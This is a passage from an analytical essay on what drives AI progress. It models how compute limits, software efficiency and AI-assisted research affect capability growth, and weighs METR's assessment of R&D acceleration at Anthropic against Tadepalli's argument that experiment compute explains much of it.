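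The fit is good, but it covers only two families and supports only the link from effective compute to horizon. It cannot show that software progress depends on experiment compute, which is the more controversial claim. Whitfill and colleagues left research labor out of their main model because they thought compute was plausibly the tighter limit. This ruled out software-only acceleration from the start. When they added human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That version still leaves out AI systems doing research, whose numbers and abilities could grow much faster.

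### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, under which compute grows at roughly its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. AI would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth slows. The delays also depend on whether the apparent flattening among the largest models is real and continues. If so, a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

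*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on training costs, describes a sharper slowdown. The computing power of the leading training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, partly because developers spent 2.35 times as much each year. At that rate, a single system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which, according to the essay, is out of reach without a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as computing gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Under the proportional rule, the horizon's doubling time then rises from 7 months to about 26.

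Software progress would take time to respond to a slowdown in compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment has a half-life of months, and they ignore the delay. Their equations imply a half-life of 0.69 ÷ (λ × growth of X). If λ is 1, that is about six months while compute grows 3.55-fold a year, but two years once it grows only 1.4-fold. A smaller λ makes it longer. A writer replying to *Slowdown After 2028* similarly expected that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would not visibly slow AI progress until 2031 or 2032. A government that limited compute might therefore wait years for the full effect on software, although limits on training runs would apply at once.

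So far the horizon has grown faster than the old trend. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the models Faisal describes in November 2026, it doubled four times, from about two hours to a working week. At the seven-month pace, it would have doubled twice in those 15 months and reached a working week only around the start of 2028. In OpenAI's earlier data, compute and horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the proportional rule could explain the new pace only if R&D compute were growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates of growth in the world's AI computing power are much lower, at about 2.5-fold a year for chip sales and 3.3-fold for total capacity. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year.

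Measurement may account for part of this gap. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Newer training methods may also have raised γ. Another possible explanation is that AI now does part of the research, so software efficiency is growing faster than experiment compute alone would allow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports this explanation for one company. Because compute kept growing, the past year did not test the prediction about slowdowns, but it weakened the case for leaving AI labor out of the model.

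### A tenfold cut in compute

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasters behind AI 2027, includes AI labor. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes it as a way to predict when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder (full automation of coding) and superintelligence. In the model, research effort is the product of experiment throughput and research taste, which is skill at choosing what to try. AI improves both. Software efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find, much as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues.

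A 2026 analysis used the AI Futures Model to estimate how much progress would slow if a company suddenly lost 90% of its R&D compute and cut experiments, research agents and training runs by the same proportion. In the median result, progress between two levels of capability would take about six times as long as it would if the company kept its original compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The gap to a rival that kept adding chips would be wider.

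The result depends on treating training compute as a flow. Many models, including Davidson's, instead treat it as a stock, multiplying all the compute ever used for training by today's software efficiency. This works reasonably well while both grow smoothly, but it gives implausible results after a sudden cut in compute. If the modeler divides the stock by ten, predicted capability drops immediately, even though the company still has its best AI model. If the modeler leaves the stock alone and reduces only new additions to it, the calculation treats each new algorithm as if it improved training runs that ended years ago.

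A small example shows the second problem. Suppose a company has used 30 units of training compute at an efficiency of 1, then cuts its use from 30 units a year to 3. Over the next year, its software efficiency doubles. The stock method multiplies all 33 units by 2 to get 66 units of effective compute, more than double the original 30, even though the company has added only 3 units of training compute. The flow method applies the better software only to the 3 new units. At an average efficiency of 1.5, they add 4.5 units of effective compute, for a total of 34.5.

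The 2026 analysis therefore lets effective compute M accumulate at the rate T × A, where T is the compute spent on training per year. This gives

growth of M = T × A ÷ M.

When the cut reduces T tenfold, growth also falls tenfold at once, because A and M have not changed. Software then improves faster than M accumulates, so growth recovers until M and A grow at the same rate. To find that rate, let k be the size of the cut, r the resulting fall in research effort, and b the speed at which ideas get harder to find, so that the growth of A equals research effort divided by A^b. The final slowdown N follows in three steps, which compare the two companies at the same capability M:

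1. Rearranging the equation for M gives A = M × growth ÷ T. The company that lost compute has a T that is k times smaller and growth that is N times slower, so it needs software k/N times as efficient to reach the same capability.
2. Its research effort is r times smaller, and its more advanced software is harder to improve by a factor of (k/N)^b. Its software therefore grows r × (k/N)^b times more slowly.
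3. Software and effective compute now grow at the same rate, so N = r × (k/N)^b. Solving for N gives N = r^(1/(1+b)) × k^(b/(1+b)).

The slowdown, N, is a weighted average of r and k on a logarithmic scale. If ideas never get harder to find (b = 0), N equals r, because the company can make up for its missing training compute with better software and loses only research speed. If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, better software is almost impossible to get and N approaches k, the full tenfold slowdown. If research effort falls as much as compute does, N equals k for any b.

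For example, suppose a tenfold cut reduces research effort only fourfold, because researchers drop their least useful experiments first, and b is 1. N is then the square root of 40, or 6.3. The company needs software 1.6 times as efficient as its better-equipped counterpart's to reach the same capability, and progress that would have taken one year takes 6.3 years. Other values of r and b give roughly the same range of slowdowns as the published interval.

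| Fall in research effort (r) | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 4-fold | 5.4 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 6-fold | 7.1 | 7.7 | 8.8 |

Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which gives a similar figure. If λ is 0.6, a tenfold cut reduces research effort fourfold, b is about 0.63, and the slowdown is 5.7.

In simulations, the slowdown was about fivefold for a compute cut two years before the Automated Coder, and it changed little if the cut came at a different level of capability. Most of the uncertainty came from the current rate of software progress. Another important unknown was the effect of experiment compute on research. The forecasters estimated this by polling AI researchers, so r is based more on opinion than on measurement. The analysis also treats AI development as one continuous training run. A company that had to train a new model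 from scratch on a tenth of the compute would probably slow down more.

The AI Futures Model's dates are much less stable than this ratio. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a single parameter, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter does not appear in the formula for N, so the model's estimate of the effect of a compute cut can be useful even to someone who distrusts its dates.

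### When software could accelerate on its own

In the analysis of the cut, both companies keep improving with a fixed stock of chips. That improvement speeds up if AI researchers get better faster than new ideas get harder to find, and fades if they don't.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for X in the research equation gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so software progress accelerates without more compute if λ/β, the return to research, exceeds 1. With λ at 1, each tenfold gain in efficiency raises the growth rate by 58% if β is 0.8 and lowers it by 37% if β is 1.2.

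Ho and Whitfill estimated this return from the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modeling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the evidence, gives their central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's staff and compute as the inputs instead, they got about 0.95. They consider both measures poor, because paper counts miss ideas that language modelers borrowed from computer vision, and company data miss academic research. The true return could be well above or well below 1.

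A return above 1 is also not enough if AI researchers need chips for experiments. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for each case. The table applies these conditions to a return of 1.4, with compute contributing two-thirds of research effort and labor one-third, as Ho and Whitfill estimate.

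| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for acceleration | Result with a return of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (labor can replace compute) | λ/β above 1 | 1.4, so software accelerates |
| Exactly 1 | Labor's share × λ/β above 1 | 0.47, so progress fades |
| Below 1 (each needs the other) | Ideas get easier to find (β below 0) | Progress fades |

Every row uses the same evidence on returns, and only the assumption about substitution changes. In the last row, the stock of chips caps research effort. Acceleration would then require ideas to become easier to find over time. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

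### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

Epoch AI has argued that compute bottlenecks would stop a software-only acceleration early. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a reply by Davidson, quotes the argument. Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI research, so it looked at other industries. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. At that value, according to Epoch AI, acceleration would stop before software had become ten times as efficient.

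Forethought used such elasticities to calculate how much faster, at most, software could improve if a company had unlimited AI researchers but no more chips. The calculation gives labor and compute equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson considers a maximum below 10 implausible. With unlimited and extremely capable researchers, a company could optimize every part of its software, design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, which are options a washing machine factory lacks. He also argues that economists measured their elasticities where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an acceleration would raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Long-run estimates tend to be closer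 to 1 because firms eventually reorganize around whatever is plentiful, and AI researchers might do so in days.

These are good reasons to distrust the factory figures, but they do not provide better ones. Davidson's preferred range, 0.83 to 1, is based largely on his and other researchers' sense of the maximum possible speed. Within that range, compute becomes a serious limit only after research labor has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

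Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that labor and compute easily replace each other. But larger models may also need larger experiments, and the compute for an experiment near the size of the leading models became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

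The data are not enough to determine which figure is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. Once they control for training compute, the compute-to-staff ratio varies only with headcount, so the lower estimate contains almost no information about experiments. The one-third assumption is also doubtful, because Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

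The two estimates show that the disagreement is about whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. If they can learn what they need from experiments at a fixed level of capability, more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. Labor and experiments then grow together, and the elasticity hardly matters. If they need experiments near the size of the largest models, efficiency gains do not help, because the models they must test grow just as fast.

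Davidson argues from history that algorithmic progress does not need large experiments. Over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero but weaker evidence against one of 0.8, since the number of researchers grew rapidly in the same period and could have made up the difference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* supports the view that large experiments are needed, because most of the gains it measured came from innovations that help more at larger scale, which researchers might struggle to recognize in small tests.

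A direct experiment would be more informative than either argument. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing what they discover. They concede that testing whether small-scale results hold for the largest models would require a frontier training run, which few organizations can afford.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This approach does not use the elasticity of substitution. If the return to research is 1 and each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points, acceleration sustains itself when every point raises research effort by at least 15%.

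The best available estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was uncertain. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is equivalent to a 9% gain compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points may have raised productivity by more.

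Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, a 1% gain in effective compute leads to research that adds another 0.56%, which leads to a further 0.31%, and so on. The gains add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, this would shorten the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to about 3 without faster growth in compute. The measured doubling time is now 3.6 months. The agreement is suggestive at best, given the doubts about the productivity figure and the time that feedback needs to build up, but feedback could plausibly explain the gap between horizon growth and compute growth.

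Even if AI does the research, progress may still depend on chips. With a feedback of 0.56, halving the growth of compute and staff would still eventually halve the growth of capability, though from a faster starting pace. Progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if the feedback were above 1, and perhaps only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce growth spurts. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves half of its maximum efficiency, AI can double that efficiency only once, and further progress has to come from parts that are harder to improve.

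These calculations assume that each point of capability keeps adding the same percentage to research effort. If AI researchers become plentiful while experiment compute stays scarce, each point will add less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits this possibility because it models only how AI replaces human labor, a factor that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. The literature also depends on few people, with Whitfill co-writing four of the works discussed here. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions stress-test compute-based models as thoroughly as others test climate models. Such tests would require figures that AI companies rarely publish, especially how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold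 in six months, but nobody outside the company knows the share itself.

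## Measurements of what drives AI progress

Any model of AI progress needs estimates of how fast software efficiency grows and how much of that growth comes from human researchers, AI agents and chips. Analysts have estimated the growth rate from public data for years. Outsiders had much less evidence about the causes of growth until METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic in 2026.

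### How fast software efficiency grows

Analysts usually track software efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a fixed test score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate how fast that amount falls. The simpler one is to find the models that reached the score with the least compute at each date and draw a line through them. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, so a line may have only a few points, and some lines imply implausible gains of 30,000-fold a year.

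The alternative is to fit a statistical model of compute, scores and time to many AI models at once. This uses more data but needs more assumptions. One such study, by the essay's author, assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that some companies have better methods and data than others, and that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the study's estimate.

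For years, many analyses assumed that AI training became about three times more efficient each year. Published estimates now range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. These estimates mostly exclude improvements in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, in which developers now teach it to reason. Epoch AI's best guess for the efficiency gain across all training compute, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

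Whether chips or software look more important depends largely on which figure is used. The table assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is in the middle of Epoch AI's range.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Software's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of the interval) | 32% |
| 3-fold (older figure) | 42% |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 60% |
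| 50-fold (high end) | 72% |

The newer figure gives software the larger share, but the interval is too wide to rule out the opposite. Direct comparisons between models suggest slower gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI infers a gain of two- to fivefold a year from how MMLU scores rise with compute. Developers may also train for the tests, which would make every estimate of this kind too high for practical work.

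### Better data and better algorithms

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency seems implausible if it has to come from new algorithms alone. At that rate, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are not that different.

Better data probably explains much of the gap. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter their text heavily and add synthetic data, which other models generate for training. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT and needed only 3% of BERT's training compute.

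That saving was possible only because somebody had already trained BERT. Distillation makes it much cheaper to match an existing model, but a developer trying to surpass the best existing model has no better model to distill. Estimates that include distilled models therefore overstate how much software has reduced the cost of reaching a new level of capability. Some studies designed to exclude distilled models still find fast progress, which is one reason Epoch AI considers the question open.

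The other explanation is that some algorithms help more at larger scale. The clearest evidence comes from the 2025 study of the origins of algorithmic progress, which compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. To match the Transformer's performance, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

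These two results imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the advantage nearly doubles every year, even without new inventions. Analysts would record this growth as software progress. If compute stopped growing, the advantage would stop growing too.

Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from the LSTM to modern methods exceeds 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. But the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about a millionth of that compute. Epoch AI also points out that models improved during a recent year when training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

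### Advances that need large amounts of compute

Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab tried to sort individual advances by how much they depend on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) calls an advance compute-independent if it helps small models and also helps larger ones. A compute-dependent advance does little for small models, or even harms them, and helps only when a developer has a lot of compute.

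The team reviewed successive versions of well-documented models, including the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, to see which techniques appeared at which sizes. They then trained a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with and without several of the techniques. For each technique they tested, they calculated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more compute a developer would need to get the same performance without it.

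Three compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. They were layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range; rotary embeddings, which encode each word's position; and FlashAttention, a faster method for one of the Transformer's main calculations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training gain at this size, although several large models use it. For the Transformer, the team used a gain of 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all historical gains.

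The team measured the 3.5-fold gain, but the comparison with larger gains is much weaker evidence, because they took those gains from the literature and did not test any technique at several scales. They also left out post-training and inference methods, where much recent progress has occurred. The 99% figure depends almost entirely on how they classified the Transformer, because nearly all the compute-dependent advances they found were the Transformer or designs derived from it.

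That classification is doubtful, because in the LSTM comparison a modern Transformer was already six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a few seconds. By Josephson's own definition, an advance that helps small models and helps large ones even more is compute-independent. A researcher with a few chips could have noticed the advantage and seen that it grew with compute. Researchers may therefore need little compute to recognize a good idea, even when benefiting fully from it requires a great deal.

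This would also explain why Barnett's estimate seems to conflict with Josephson's. Barnett counted innovations, estimating that developers could have made half of 36 with only eight H100s, whereas Josephson added up the gains from innovations. Most ideas may take little compute to find, while most of the benefit may come from a few that large computers make valuable.

Davidson argues that algorithms kept improving while near-frontier experiments became rarer, which supports the same conclusion. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown too. A test on several hundred H100s is small for a leading company but far larger than most university groups can run. Experiments of this size may be large enough to show which ideas will work at scale. If so, companies need plenty of compute for experiments but not constant frontier-sized runs.

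DeepSeek-V3's training efficiency is hard to credit to software or chips alone. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B. The difference suggests that software mattered, and DeepSeek had to work around American export controls. But Josephson found that the model's most valuable techniques work best at large scale, so a developer with far fewer chips would have gained less from them. Such compute-dependent advances make infrastructure-driven and capability-driven scenarios hard to separate, because each advance requires one discovery and then more chips every year.

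### The price of running a model

Falling prices are another sign of better efficiency, and they are easier to observe than training compute. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

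In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, about 1/725 of the price.

These are prices for running models that already exist. They exclude the cost of the research and training that first made the score possible, and they can fall for reasons other than better methods, such as cheaper chips or competition that reduces profit margins. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies briefly charge a premium before rivals catch up. In a comment on their essay, Nils Lehr raised the opposite problem, that some prices may be below cost because investors subsidize AI companies.

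The cost of being first to reach a new level of capability has risen over the same period, because the largest training runs use four to five times as much compute each year. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on the first model to reach some level. If software efficiency improves tenfold over the next year, a rival can then train an equally good model for about $100 million, and customers can use it for a fraction of the original price. By then, the leader may be spending several billion dollars on the next level.

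Cheaper use does not remove the need for that spending. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that earlier models could not have done with any amount of inference compute, largely by teaching them to make good use of longer reasoning. Making existing models cheaper cannot add such capabilities, so the 13-fold figure is better evidence about how quickly a capability spreads than about how quickly new ones appear.

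Prices can still affect the pace of research. If running an agent of a given ability costs a thirteenth as much as it did a year ago, the same budget pays for 13 times as many agents. METR set out to measure whether this speeds up the development of new models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

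The main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

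Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models make it less likely that Anthropic made one large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at its usual pace, as a skeptic could argue from public models alone. A single jump would not imply faster progress in 2027. However, outsiders cannot check the unreleased models.

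METR's separate measurements of the time horizon agree with the higher estimate. The doubling time fell from about 7 months to 3.6, so the time horizon is also growing 1.9 times as fast. This evidence is only partly independent because both measures favor tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the results may not carry over to more complex work.

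METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure, and Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent progress from accelerating further over the next year.

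### How productive the researchers would have to be

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra explains why in steps:

1. If half of past growth in effective compute came from software and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If two-thirds came from software, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
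2. Under Cotra's square-root rule for labor and experiment compute, labor alone then has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
3. Ideas also get harder to find sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate is tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but surveys of this kind are weak evidence. People find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and they may count work they would not otherwise have bothered to do. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, explained that even a fourfold gain would require AI to be as useful as letting every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Redwood considered that very unlikely for the Mythos model.

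The assessment surprised several of the people who had studied the question most closely. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. These people may have been too cautious, or their evidence may have been too thin to support a confident estimate.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

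Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted, and Mowshowitz says the analysis of possible bottlenecks was too. Readers can therefore examine the 1.9 figure but have to take the 80% largely on trust. Seeing the redacted material might not settle the matter, because METR says that much of the evidence in it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

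An earlier case shows how much private details can change a reader's impression. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and included a higher figure as plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

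### Tadepalli's objection

METR ruled out training compute as the explanation for the speed-up, but companies also use compute to run experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued on November 28 that R&D compute, by which he mainly means this experiment compute, could account for a large part of the speed-up.

He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45.

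If AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive but its experiment compute stays the same, software progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company also quadruples its experiment compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 4^0.45, or about 1.9, making it four times as fast overall.

Tadepalli argues that a sensible company would increase its compute in proportion to its research labor. More productive researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each additional chip more valuable. In the formula, the benefit of one more unit of compute depends only on the ratio of labor to compute. If the cost per unit of compute stays the same however much the company uses, the company should keep buying compute until that ratio returns to its original level. A fourfold rise in labor then leads to a fourfold rise in compute.

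Because the two effects multiply, comparing their shares requires a logarithmic scale. When both inputs rise equally, labor contributes 55% and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, so 44% of the total acceleration comes from AI, 36% from compute, and 20% still from other causes. The next table shows how AI's share depends on the increase in experiment compute, again for a fourfold rise in labor.

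| Increase in experiment compute | Speed of software progress | Labor's share of the speed-up | AI's share of the total acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 times | 100% | 80% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.6 times | 81% | 65% |
| 2-fold | 2.9 times | 71% | 57% |
| 4-fold | 4 times | 55% | 44% |

AI's share falls below half once experiment compute has risen more than about 2.8-fold.

The weakest assumption is that compute costs the same per unit at any quantity. Chips are scarce, so a company that wants more for experiments may have to take them from training or from paying customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share would reach 80%, with compute supplying the rest, only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of use. Anthropic would then have made less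 than a third of the adjustment that the simple version predicts.

### Whether compute could have grown that much

Additional compute can accelerate progress only if compute grows faster than before, because its earlier growth already contributed to the earlier pace. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Anthropic's experiment compute had followed the same trend and then ended a year at four times the trend level, it would have grown sixteenfold that year.

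With total compute growing fourfold, the share going to experiments would have had to quadruple. That is impossible if the share was already above a quarter, as it may well have been at such a research-focused company. A doubling is more plausible, and would mean that AI accounted for about 57% of the acceleration.

This is a good but not decisive reason to doubt the 44% figure. A smaller gain in labor would require a smaller rise in compute, and the fourfold trend is an average, so growth in the past year could have been much faster. Anthropic also had the money to expand. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year.

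The interviews provide some support for Tadepalli. According to Barlark, one Anthropic researcher told METR that the remaining bottlenecks were ideas and compute, no longer code. Another described trying many more experiments at once. If labor and compute complement each other more strongly than the formula assumes, more of the progress should be attributed to the extra experiments. The interviews show that researchers want compute, but they don't show how much more of it researchers received.

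Tadepalli and METR may also be answering different questions. In the fourfold example, Anthropic's software would progress 2.1 times as fast with its AI agents but without the additional compute, 1.9 times as fast with the compute but without the agents, and four times as fast with both. But Anthropic would have had little reason to add so much experiment compute if AI had not given its researchers more ideas to test. METR could therefore reasonably attribute the whole effect to AI, and Tadepalli considers this a possible explanation of the 80% figure.

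If AI prompted the increase in experiment compute, the acceleration began with capability, but a limit on chips could still remove much of it. In the example, holding experiment compute to its old trend would reduce the speed-up from 4 times to 2.1 times. Tadepalli therefore sees his result as a case for regulating R&D compute. That approach has limits, however, because software would still improve about twice as fast as before.

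### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful figure would be Anthropic's monthly experiment compute since early 2024, excluding compute used for final training runs, research agents and serving customers. If it rose far above its earlier trend after October 2025, that would strongly support Tadepalli's account. If it stayed close to the trend, METR's 80% would look about right.

Public estimates of AI developers' computing power do not show how much goes to each use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* combines research, training and inference in its figures for five leading developers, so a company's figure would stay the same if it moved half its chips from serving customers to running experiments.

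Researchers would also need a better measure of labor. Anthropic could randomly assign comparable research tasks to staff with and without its newest models, then record how long each group took and how useful the results were. A twelvefold productivity gain would be hard to reconcile with an equal rise in compute, because the formula would then predict software progress twelve times as fast. If the gain were threefold, experiment compute would also have to have risen nearly threefold to explain a doubling of overall progress.

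The exponents of 0.55 and 0.45 also need testing. Ho and Whitfill's proposed experiment with compute budgets could partly test them. Companies' records of what they give up to run another experiment would show whether the price of compute rises as steeply as METR's figure seems to require.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers to publish regular figures on how much of its research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. It also plans to give outside evaluators lasting access to its internal data. In the dispute over the 80%, an index of experiment compute, with October 2025 set at 100 and the earlier trend alongside it, would be enough to show which row of the second table is closest to the truth. Anthropic could publish this index without revealing how many chips it owns.

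## Evidence on geopolitics and control of the supply chain

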